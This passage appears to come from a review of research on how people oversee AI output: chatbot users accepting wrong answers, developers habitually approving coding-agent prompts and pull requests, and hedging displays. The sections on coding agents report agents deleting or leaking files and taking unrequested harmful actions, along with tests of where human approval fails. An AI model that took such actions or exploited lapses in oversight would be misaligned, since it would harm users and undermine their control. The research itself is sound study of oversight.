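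Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. They measure it by whether someone followed a wrong answer, which doesn't show how much the person scrutinized it. Someone who worked through the puzzle, reached the tempting wrong answer and then saw the chatbot give the same one would count as having surrendered.

The confidence results are harder to explain away. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for people without it, and those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. In a later experiment, people rated their confidence after each puzzle, and it was about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. As with the silent GPS fault, using the wrong answers seems to have felt no different from using the right ones.

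People who expressed more trust in AI also followed more of the wrong answers. In the first experiment, each additional standard deviation of trust was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. This is a much stronger link than most studies of cockpit automation found between trust and monitoring. However, people rated their trust after the puzzles, so their experience with the chatbot may have affected the rating, and the study measured whether they accepted answers rather than whether they checked them. Trust may also matter more when people have no instrument to look at and little other information to use. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers.

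### Money and feedback

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave tried to make about half of the 450 participants more careful. They offered this group 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. This group rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the other group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than just more suspicious.

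Everyone in this experiment also did one puzzle without the chatbot, a comparison the accountability studies lacked. Payment and feedback raised accuracy on that puzzle from 42.4 to 64.2 per cent, a gain of about 22 points. On puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, accuracy rose from 30.7 to 45.5 per cent, or about 15 points. The extra care therefore helped at least as much without the chatbot as when the chatbot was wrong. People probably rejected more wrong answers because they were working out more of the puzzles themselves. Even with payment and feedback, they were much less accurate when the chatbot was wrong than when they worked alone.

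The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. The feedback alone may have had a substantial effect, because it showed people when an answer they had copied was wrong, which ordinary chatbot users seldom learn straight away.

In the second experiment, a time limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered accuracy by about 13 points on puzzles with the chatbot available, but people followed its wrong answers about as often as they did without a limit.

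### Questions with no way to check

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people across five experiments six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Nobody can work out such details, and participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that are seldom described online, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong.

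In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for people who could choose to ask the AI. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in a replication the researchers showed people its saved wrong answers instead. This time, people without AI declined 44 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for those who could ask it.

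The next three experiments added financial incentives for some participants, who earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 4, the AI's answer also appeared automatically, as a summary does above search results.

| Experiment | Declined to answer, without AI and with AI | Answered correctly, without AI and with AI |
|---|---|---|
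| Study 2, no payment | 17% and 1% | 28% and 10% |
| Study 2, payment | 21% and 2% | 33% and 17% |
| Study 3, no payment | 32% and 2% | 28% and 11% |
| Study 3, payment | 41% and 8% | 27% and 16% |
| Study 4, no payment | 35% and 1% | 27% and 7% |
| Study 4, payment | 39% and 7% | 27% and 14% |

People who could use the AI gave fewer right answers in total, so its wrong answers must have led some of them to pass over a right answer they knew or would have guessed. They were also much more confident. Without payment, confidence averaged 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without it.

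Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, following it can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool. People with AI did lose more money in Study 3, where the payment rule implies an average loss of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI. But participants presumably didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong. Under this rule, answering pays whenever a person has a better than even chance of being right, and in Study 2 the paid participants with AI rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100. Given that confidence, it made sense to answer, and their mistake was to think that a chatbot would know the answers to such questions.

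On this reading, "I don't know" became rare because people thought they knew the answer, not because they had become unwilling to admit when they didn't. The experiments don't settle this, and Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether the cause is trust in the AI, having an answer readily available or the effect of fluent wording.

Payment helped a little. In Study 3, it reduced the number of questions on which people asked the AI from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six. In Study 4, where people couldn't avoid seeing the advice, payment still doubled the share of right answers, so they must have rejected some of that advice. In both studies, payment made almost no difference to accuracy without AI, unlike with the puzzles, probably because trying harder can help people solve a puzzle but not remember the colour of a uniform. Some paid participants may have looked up the answers, but the researchers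 did not record whether they did.

### Why these figures are not error rates

Neither set of experiments shows how often chatbot users act on a mistake. That depends on how often the chatbot is wrong and how often people accept its wrong answers. If it were wrong 5 per cent of the time and people accepted 80 per cent of its errors, they would accept a wrong answer to about four questions in every hundred.

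The experimenters decided how often the chatbot would be wrong. Shaw and Nave made it wrong about half the time, and Marcoccia and colleagues made it wrong almost always. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5.5, on the film questions. All of them failed on the hardest question but were often right about the others.

People may accept a different share of a chatbot's errors in daily life than in these studies. Participants had not chosen the questions and had little to lose. Shaw and Nave also told their online participants not to use other aids, which ruled out the most obvious way to check a chatbot. The figures could be too high for these reasons, but they could also be too low, since people may check less when errors are rare.

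### Accepting at once and coming to trust

These experiments were too short to fit the usual explanation, in which people check a tool less as they come to trust it. Participants answered six or seven questions, and in the film experiments the chatbot was wrong almost throughout, so they could hardly have come to trust it because of its performance there.

The participants may have brought trust from using other chatbots or from what they had heard. In the film experiments, nobody saw the model's name, so any such trust must have been in AI systems generally, not in that model's record. This fits with Muir and Moray's finding that faith came first when people met a new machine, although Jieun Lee's later studies did not find the same.

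Other studies also describe people accepting AI output almost immediately. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026), Islam, Sami and colleagues had 63 people try a system that helps researchers review scientific literature and requires them to approve its work at several stages. After a short trial, 22 said they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking. These were stated intentions, and people might be more careful with their own research.

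Some people accept AI output at first and become more doubtful later, which is nearly the reverse of the usual account, in which people stop checking a tool as they come to trust it. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) reports interviews in which novices had at first accepted the chatbot's fluent answers and then became more critical with experience. *Say It My Way* cites earlier reports of the same sequence among blind users, who accepted descriptions unchecked until they learned what mistakes were common.

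The difference may depend on whether people find out about mistakes. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations (false but plausible statements produced by language models). About two-thirds of those who used such models said they had come across a hallucination. Over half of this group said they had recognised it by the poor quality of the content, which suggests they remembered the obvious mistakes. Another 14 per cent of users didn't know whether they had come across any. Catching a mistake doesn't always lower trust, since 49 per cent of users said their trust hadn't changed.

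### Changes during a session

A few studies have tracked people's opinions while they used an AI system. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), 302 people wrote with the help of a language model. On a seven-point scale, their average trust rose by 0.111 points per turn, and their belief in their own ability fell by 0.115. At that rate, ten turns would raise trust by about a point. In the pasteurisation experiments, people with high trust and low self-confidence tended to leave the work to the automation. But these trust ratings don't measure checking, and people can grow more trusting and still check, as the students did in Reichenbach's experiment.

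He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, also observed people checking AI output. They recruited 13 people from a US industrial research laboratory to correct plans in which a language model had divided a question among several specialised AI agents. One question was how many chapters the Harry Potter books have on average, which required the agents to find the number for each book and then calculate the average. The plan might contain a fault for the participant to repair. Each person worked on eight questions in a visit lasting 70 to 171 minutes.

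Participants carefully checked the intermediate results at first. Later they accepted plausible-looking results without verifying them, while their trust in the system's automatic editing features grew. The researchers call this a paradox, but the usual account of trust predicts that people check less as their trust grows.

However, this is weak evidence for that explanation. The questionnaire before the session asked whether people trusted information from language models to be accurate, and the one afterwards asked whether they had trusted the automatic features to make appropriate changes. A difference between the answers doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's trust had grown. He and his colleagues also attribute the drop in checking to fatigue, which builds up over two hours whatever people think of the tool. In Thackray and Touchstone's study, students watching a radar screen got tired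 whether or not they had a computer aid. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could give some participants a rest halfway through, or replace the system with an unfamiliar one when they were already tired.

None of these studies followed the same users for weeks, and Shaw and Nave list the effect of repeated use among the open questions. A longer study would have to record which answers people verified and which of those were wrong. It would also have to use the same model throughout, because updating the chatbot partway through changes the error rate that users are trying to learn.

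### What users say about checking

Surveys give conflicting impressions of how much people check AI output. Pyae surveyed 153 people, mostly students and mostly daily chatbot users, and 67.3 per cent agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66 per cent of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and an EY survey in which fewer than a third of users regularly checked it.

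Some of this conflict may come from the questions. A person who usually checks, but once sent a summary without reading the source, could truthfully report both double-checking and relying on unchecked output. "Double-check" can also mean anything from opening a textbook to rereading the reply, and people may overstate how much they check because few like to describe themselves as careless. The groups also differed, since Pyae recruited from technology-oriented online communities.

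Pyae found no detectable relation between trust and checking, with a correlation of 0.01. This fits the evidence from automation that trust ratings predict checking poorly. But Pyae measured each with a single question, and when five people who had given the same answer to every item were left out, the correlation became −0.12, with a margin of error extending to −0.28. The survey therefore does not rule out a modest tendency to check less when trust is higher. In an experiment reported in *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface that linked claims to evidence lowered people's trust in the language model without significantly changing how much they relied on it.

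Comparing what the same people say and do would be more informative. The study by He and colleagues comes closest to this. Before the session, participants rated their habit of verifying what language models tell them at 5.31 out of seven on average, but they later accepted plausible results without checking them. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) is better designed for this comparison, because it both asks participants which sources they used and logs whether they followed links or searched the internet. The pilots' false memories are a reason to prefer the log to participants' own accounts.

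### Checking where it matters

Someone who doesn't check every answer may still be using a chatbot sensibly, because some checks take more effort than they are worth. When a person asks for birthday party ideas, for example, a wrong answer does little harm, and there may be nothing to check it against.

The output people say they always verify roughly follows this logic. In Pyae's survey, 68.0 per cent named factual content, 51.6 per cent numbers and 47.7 per cent work-related output, while only 36.6 per cent named creative ideas. Some of Ryser's participants described adjusting their trust to the stakes. One trusted the information completely when an error would be acceptable, and 70 to 80 per cent when it had to be correct. Another relied on ChatGPT for everyday questions and purchases but would never trust it on important and complex matters, especially in areas they knew nothing about.

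In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used an AI agent for five tasks. They trusted it least when it drafted an email, and this was also the task where they most wanted to approve its actions. That is reasonable, because a sent email can't be taken back. But their ratings of how much they needed to verify the agent's work did not differ significantly between tasks, and a person can approve an email without checking whether its contents are true.

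Like other self-reports, these accounts may not match what people do. Even people who do what they describe can check the wrong things, because they seldom know how likely the chatbot is to be wrong on a given subject. The film questions relied on this, because a question about a well-known film sounds easy for a system that seems to have read everything.

One blind participant in *Say It My Way* trusted an app to read the text on packages aloud because they assumed it wouldn't invent information. This does no harm with most packages, but an invented or missing word in an ingredient list could be dangerous for someone with a nut allergy, and they wouldn't hear anything wrong.

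## Developers approving the work of coding agents

Developers who use coding agents can find mistakes in ways that most people asking a chatbot can't. They can run the code, test it, and read it line by line before anyone depends on it. But while fixing a bug, the agent may also install a package, delete old files, or send data to another service, and these actions can do harm that doesn't show up in the finished code.

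A developer can catch a coding agent's errors at two points. While the agent works, it may stop and show a permission prompt, which displays a proposed action, such as a command, for the developer to approve or reject. When the work is finished, someone can review the code. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the agent submits its changes as a pull request, and a reviewer approves them, requests more changes or only leaves comments.

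Developers who carefully review a coding agent's code may still approve its actions without looking closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent also said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The figure for the other developers was 67 per cent, not significantly different. Only a fifth of all respondents said they logged or audited what their agents did, so most would have few records to check if they had approved something harmful.

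### Seven months of code reviews

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people review an agent's code less carefully as they see more of it. The study used public records of pull requests that coding agents had submitted to fairly popular GitHub projects. It focused on the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, and who together wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025.

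Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an early and a late half. They also sorted all the reviews into ten groups, or deciles, by how many the reviewer had already done.

| Measure | Earlier reviews | Later reviews | Reviews compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 30.1% | 36.8% | Early and late halves |
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last deciles |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last deciles |
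| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last deciles |
| Median time from pull request to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | Early and late halves |

The approval rates look low because they are calculated per review, not per pull request. About 60 per cent of the reviews in the first decile contained only comments, and reviewers could still approve the same code later. Of the reviewers, 52 per cent came to approve more often and 28 per cent less often, so the rise doesn't come from a few unusual people.

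Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation, in which people respond less and less to a signal that repeats without consequence. On this view, a reviewer who has approved many harmless changes while the queue grows starts to approve new ones by reflex.

The approval rate rose 14.5 percentage points between the first and last deciles, more than twice its rise between the early and late halves. Part of the difference may come from who was reviewing. Half of the 400 people wrote 17 reviews or fewer, and 52 wrote at least 50. If reviews were sorted into deciles by how many the reviewer had already written, the last deciles would consist mostly of reviews by heavy reviewers, who may have been more likely to approve from the start.

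This effect may be small, though, because the two ends of a steady trend are always further apart than the averages of its two halves. If approval rose by the same amount from each decile to the next, a gap of 6.7 points between the halves would imply a gap of about 12 points between the first and last deciles. The 6.7-point gap is still safer to quote because it compares each person's early reviews with their later ones.

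### Better code or less careful reviewers

The records don't show how good the code was. Companies updated their agents during those months, and developers may have learned which tasks to give them. If the later pull requests contained fewer faults, someone who read every line as closely as before would have approved more of them. Checking somewhat less could also have been sensible, as it is with any tool whose error rate falls. Yu and colleagues found that the pull requests hadn't become shorter, but code of the same length can be better written.

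Their main argument for habituation is that comments fell as approvals rose. They argue that reviewers with good reason to trust the agents more would have approved more code but inspected it just as thoroughly. But fewer comments may not mean less inspection, because a reviewer who studies good code closely and finds nothing wrong may write nothing.

The rise in approvals may even explain most of the fall in comments. Suppose approving reviews contained no inline comments, and all other reviews averaged about 1.4 in both the first and last deciles. The rise in approvals alone would then have lowered the overall average from 1.01 to 0.81, close to the 0.79 that Yu and colleagues found. This is an extreme case, because a reviewer can approve code and still comment on it. But it means the fall in comments is weak evidence of anything beyond the rise in approvals. The same problem affects their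 finding that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56).

The longer waiting times are also ambiguous. Yu and colleagues suggest that pull requests sat in a queue for longer and that reviewers then spent less time reading them. A growing backlog would fit the cockpit experiments, where people missed failures when they had other tasks to do at the same time. But the records give only the time between when a pull request was opened and when the review was submitted, and nobody measured how much of that time the reviewer spent reading.

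Eye-tracking comes closer to measuring this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, mention a study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as written by a language model but did not review it more thoroughly overall. That study doesn't show how developers' reviewing changes over months.

Reviewers might also have become more lenient about all code. To test this, Yu and colleagues collected reviews of pull requests written by people in the same projects. In January 2025, the approval rate was 30.7 per cent for agents' code and 37.8 per cent for human code. By June, the rate for human code had dropped to 29.1 per cent, and the rate for agents' code was about 10 points above that. General leniency therefore looks unlikely. Habituation could explain the divergence, but so could better agents, since improvements in their code would not affect how often reviewers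 approved human code. Neither habituation nor better agents would explain why approval of human code fell.

This comparison is also by calendar month, so it doesn't follow individuals as they gain experience. Only 26 reviewers of agents' code had enough data in both periods to follow them this way. Yu and colleagues also fit a statistical model to most of the 400 reviewers, and found that experience predicted approval better than the date did. But a person's experience increases with the date, so the two are hard to separate with 17 reviews.

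When the agents are considered separately, the rise in approval was clear only for GitHub Copilot, at 9.1 points, as one might expect if Copilot had improved most. But among people who had reviewed several agents, approval rose by roughly 9 to 10 points for Copilot, Codex and Devin, which suggests that the reviewers had changed. This second comparison includes only 75 reviewer-agent pairs.

Yu and colleagues found that people approved more of the agents' code as they gained experience, but acknowledge that they can't establish why without a measure of code quality. The study also can't show whether people missed more errors.

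### Warnings that people stop noticing

Developers have more opportunity to become habituated to permission prompts than to code reviews. The typical reviewer in the GitHub study wrote 17 reviews in seven months, while a developer may answer dozens of prompts in a day.

Security researchers have studied the same problem in browser warnings and in phone apps' requests for access to data. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary of this research, people pay limited attention to such requests and often don't understand them, and repeated exposure can reduce their attention further. Someone who has clicked through fifty similar warnings without harm has little reason to expect the next one to be different, and even if it is, it will probably look the same.

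Habituation doesn't require trust in the tool. A developer may think an agent is mediocre and still stop reading its requests, because they have learned to ignore the approval prompt itself. Habituation also differs from fatigue, which should ease after a rest. A ship's crew could also habituate to the loud alarms that the NTSB recommended after the Royal Majesty ran aground, if the alarms sounded every few minutes while the ship was on course.

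Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many people click through by reflex. The figure alone can't show that, because a perfectly attentive person would also approve 97 per cent of requests if that many were harmless.

Anthropic adds that the same product's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents before starting work. Users therefore don't approve everything an agent puts in front of them. The rejections don't mean that plans contain more errors, since people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

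### A dangerous command among routine ones

Planting a bad request is a better way to find out whether people read permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect on the computer. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it.

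Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with habituation, but also with fatigue. The later group may also have contained more careless testers from the start, if people who clicked quickly got through more prompts before the planted command appeared. Showing everyone the same number of prompts and randomly assigning the position of the dangerous command would rule out this last explanation.

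Habituation to prompts during the session would explain few of the misses, even if it caused the whole decline. If every tester had done as well as those who saw the command early, about 83 per cent would still have approved it, compared with the 86 per cent who did. Testers may instead have arrived with a habit of clicking "approve", or they may not have cared much about a project that wasn't theirs.

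Anthropic published these results when it announced that an automatic check called auto mode would replace most prompts by default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and the testers refused only six that it had allowed, so asking a person as well would have added almost nothing in this experiment. Developers might do better with their own files at stake, so 13.6 per cent is a poor estimate of how often people catch dangerous commands at work. But the experiment does show that a person can approve a plainly dangerous command even when it is in front of them.

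### Why developers approve

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 people who use coding agents at work and then surveyed 115 others. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. A third said they had three hours to deliver some work and decided to test the result and ship it without reading anything.

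Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them and 21 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, as in the surveys of chatbot users.

Respondents also said they were selective. About 77 per cent said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain wider privileges, and 64 per cent at requests they hadn't expected. This is a reasonable way to use limited attention, as long as people notice when a request is one of these kinds. Most testers in the Anthropic experiment let the planted command through even though it was clearly dangerous.

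Trust was one of several reasons developers changed how closely they watched an agent. About 32 per cent of respondents said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable, while 70 per cent said they watched more closely when the work was important or risky. One interviewee distinguished general trust in the tool from confidence in a particular action: "I trust the tool, but that doesn't mean it does what it claims to."

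Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70 per cent of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some kind of action without looking closely, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. Heavy users probably hear of more incidents and get more approval prompts, but the difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents.

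Developers can read an approval prompt carefully and still not know what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, for example by deleting them or leaking their contents. It attributed 105 of these partly to the user's role in approving actions. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command but not its effect (some cases involved both). For example, a request to run a project's set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, and the prompt doesn't show that code.

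Students in the life-support simulation opened readings that proved the aid wrong but didn't take them in. A developer who reads only a script's name, by contrast, has no such evidence, and reading the name more slowly won't provide any. The check therefore takes time but has almost no chance of finding the error. The reports can't show how common this is, because they leave out the times when someone refused a bad request or approved a harmless one.

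If too many prompts were the main problem, people should decide better when they see fewer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three permission designs in a study of 113 people who were not software professionals. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. Another first set rules for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. In the third group, a model reviewed the actions.

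The people who set rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but the share of unrequested actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. They approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

The designs differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show that having fewer prompts made people less careful. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to wear anyone out. But the result is a reason to doubt that people will judge prompts well just because there are fewer of them.

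### Approving automatically and interrupting more

Some developers stop answering approval prompts and let the agent proceed until something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports, using records from Claude Code, that this is more common among experienced users. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

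Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent for new users. This suggests that experienced users had not simply stopped supervising. Anthropic interprets the difference as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each step and instead watch the work and intervene when necessary.

In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, about 69 per cent of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when they needed to, but 40 per cent said they sometimes let agents run with little active monitoring. In the interviews Salerno and colleagues also carried out, one interviewee described crossing their fingers and hoping.

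Anthropic's average rates of automatic approval and interruption could both have risen even if half of the experienced users had become more watchful while the other half had switched on automatic approval and stopped looking. Checking this would require a separate interruption rate for sessions with automatic approval. Users who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to stay, and they may have preferred automatic approval from early on.

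More interruptions don't necessarily mean that people step in more often. Someone who approves each action can stop one by refusing it, while someone who approves automatically has to interrupt. In Anthropic's later figures, users refused 3 per cent of prompts. If each turn contained four prompts, a number assumed here for illustration, about 11 per cent of turns would include a refusal, more than the 9 per cent of turns that experienced users interrupt. Measuring how often people step in therefore requires counting both refusals and interruptions.

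Not every interruption catches an error. Anthropic used its own model to classify why users interrupted the agent. About 32 per cent of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent were because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. In other cases, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step alone.

Watching an agent and approving its commands catch different mistakes. Someone who watches for several minutes can notice that the agent has misunderstood the task, which a person approving one command at a time could miss because each command might look fine on its own. But a command that deletes a folder may finish before anyone can interrupt it, so checking beforehand is much more useful for that kind of mistake, provided the person reads the command. Automatic approval combined with watching is therefore a different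 kind of oversight if the person does watch, but it gives less protection against mistakes that take effect at once.

### What would count as better oversight

To decide which arrangement works better, researchers need to know how many errors got through and how much harm they did. Approval and interruption rates don't measure either. Anthropic has published two comparisons that come closer to doing so.

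Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the most challenging tasks doubled among Anthropic's own staff, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, the models and the product were also changing during this period, and an agent can complete a task while causing damage elsewhere.

For its August 2026 announcement, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users had chosen the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its percentage would also be lower even if harm were equally common in both modes. Because auto mode automatically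 checks each action, the comparison is weak evidence about people who approve everything and rely on watching.

A fairer test would randomly assign developers to approve each action or to let the agent run while they watch, using the same agent and tasks. The experimenters could plant harmless versions of both kinds of mistake, a single bad command and a gradual departure from the task, and record who caught each one and how soon. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends a similar test for organisations that rely on human approval, in which reviewers are given proposals with significant errors and the proposals are blocked before they take effect. It notes that when approval is only a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy describes.

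The test would have to last for months to cover as much experience as the GitHub and Claude Code records do. Researchers could also track how much of the approved code developers later had to repair or withdraw. If the reviewers in the GitHub study approved more because the agents had improved, the share of approved code that needed repair should have stayed level or fallen. A rising share would suggest that the reviewers were missing more errors.

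## What an AI says about its own reliability

Someone with dozens of answers or permission prompts can't check them all carefully, so it would help if the AI system flagged the doubtful ones. Nadine Sarter tested this idea with pilots a few years after the icing experiment in which inaccurate advice was worse than no aid.

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice. They told half the pilots only how reliable the aid was overall, and showed the other half a continually updated measure of the aid's confidence. According to a presentation published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, this display showed both the current confidence level and how it had changed over time.

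The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. Both groups could tell from the aircraft that something was wrong, but pilots who could also see that the aid's confidence was low had a reason to doubt its advice.

An overall reliability figure gives a pilot the same reason to doubt every piece of advice. A confidence level that rises and falls can show which advice to doubt. Bayes' rule makes the difference exact:

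odds that an answer is wrong, given a warning = odds beforehand × P(warning | wrong) / P(warning | right)

If a warning is six times as common on wrong answers as on right ones, a reader who sees it should multiply their estimate of the odds of an error by six. The standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes appears beside every answer, so it gives the reader no reason to change that estimate.

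Such a notice can still correct a new user who thinks chatbots are always right. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* cites a study in which disclaimers about a language model's limitations reduced excessive trust. But people who already know that chatbots make mistakes can't use the notice to judge whether a particular answer is wrong.

### Hedging on the right answers

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and the user has time to check 20. How much a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" helps the user depends on which answers the chatbot adds it to.

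| Answers with a hedge | Share of hedged answers that are wrong | Share of other answers that are wrong | Errors among 20 answers checked, hedged ones first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, including 8 errors | 40% | 2.5% | 8 |
| 20 at random | 10% | 10% | 2 on average |
| All 100 | 10% | No other answers | 2 on average |

The well-placed hedges also help a user who has time to check everything. In the earlier example, a check took 3 minutes and found 80 per cent of errors, and the user lost an hour to each missed error. With hedges on all 100 answers, the user should check every one, for a total of 420 minutes, including the time lost to two missed errors. With the well-placed hedges, the user can check only 20 answers. More errors are missed (3.6 on average), but the total falls to 276 minutes.

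Two of those errors come without a hedge, and a user may take that as a sign that the answer is safe. Radiologists may have made a similar mistake when they missed cancers that their software had not marked.

A well-calibrated system may still not help people notice its errors. If it gives 90 per cent confidence for every answer and is right 90 per cent of the time, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence is as uninformative as the standing notice. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a more useful kind of model, whose stated uncertainty is higher when it is wrong, so that its 10 per cent of errors don't look like its right answers.

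### People given hedged answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine and let them all search the internet. Most participants also saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four right and four wrong. Half of the answers shown to one group began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", while half of those shown to another group began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

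First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9 to 74.8 per cent and raised the share of correct final answers from 63.9 to 72.8 per cent. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. People without the AI did best, answering 74.2 per cent of questions correctly, though this AI was wrong unusually often.

The experimenters placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue to whether an answer was wrong. The hedges probably helped because half of the answers were wrong, which made any extra doubt likely to be useful. They also seem to have made people more careful in general. When a wrong answer had no hedge, people in the first-person group still answered correctly about 44 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for people who never saw a hedge. This comparison is exploratory, but it gives no sign that people took the absence of a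 hedge as reassurance.

People in the first-person group said they had done their own internet search for 34 per cent of hedged answers and 23 per cent of the others. However, they didn't click the links in hedged answers more often. They rated the system's trustworthiness almost the same as people who saw no hedges did, so the hedges changed how much people relied on the system without a matching change in this measure of trust.

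In 2026, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang reported a similar experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, using the model's own estimates of its uncertainty. They divided 192 people into four equal groups and gave them eight medical questions, again with four right and four wrong AI answers. One group saw no estimate, another saw a single score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each step of the argument, and the last saw uncertain words shaded in red.

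None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 61.7 per cent with the single score to 65.7 per cent with no uncertainty shown. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often (73.0 per cent of the time, compared with 67.4 per cent without it). The shading showed how probable each word was when the model produced it. This probability can differ from the chance that a claim is true, because a model can split probability between two words that mean the same thing.

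People who saw a score for each step searched the internet to check 25 per cent of answers, compared with 34 per cent for people who saw no scores. But they checked about 34 per cent of the wrong answers and only 16 per cent of the right ones, and they accepted wrong answers about as often as people without scores. Many of the checks they skipped may therefore have been on answers that were right.

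The researchers suggest that the displays failed to improve accuracy partly because models are often overconfident. They also balanced the questions by whether the answer was correct and by the amount of uncertainty. If they balanced these independently, people could not have used the scores to tell which answers were wrong. The model was GPT-4o mini, so even this recent experiment doesn't show how people respond to a current model's confidence.

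### What the model knows and what users infer

A language model's internal probabilities can contain information about its errors that its wording doesn't convey. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read models' answers and explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was right. They compared these estimates with the probabilities the models had assigned to their own answers.

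The score for each set of estimates is how often a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfectly separating right answers from wrong ones scores 1. The three models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people reading the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The well-placed hedges in the example above would score 0.83 if ties counted as half, which is somewhat better than these models did.

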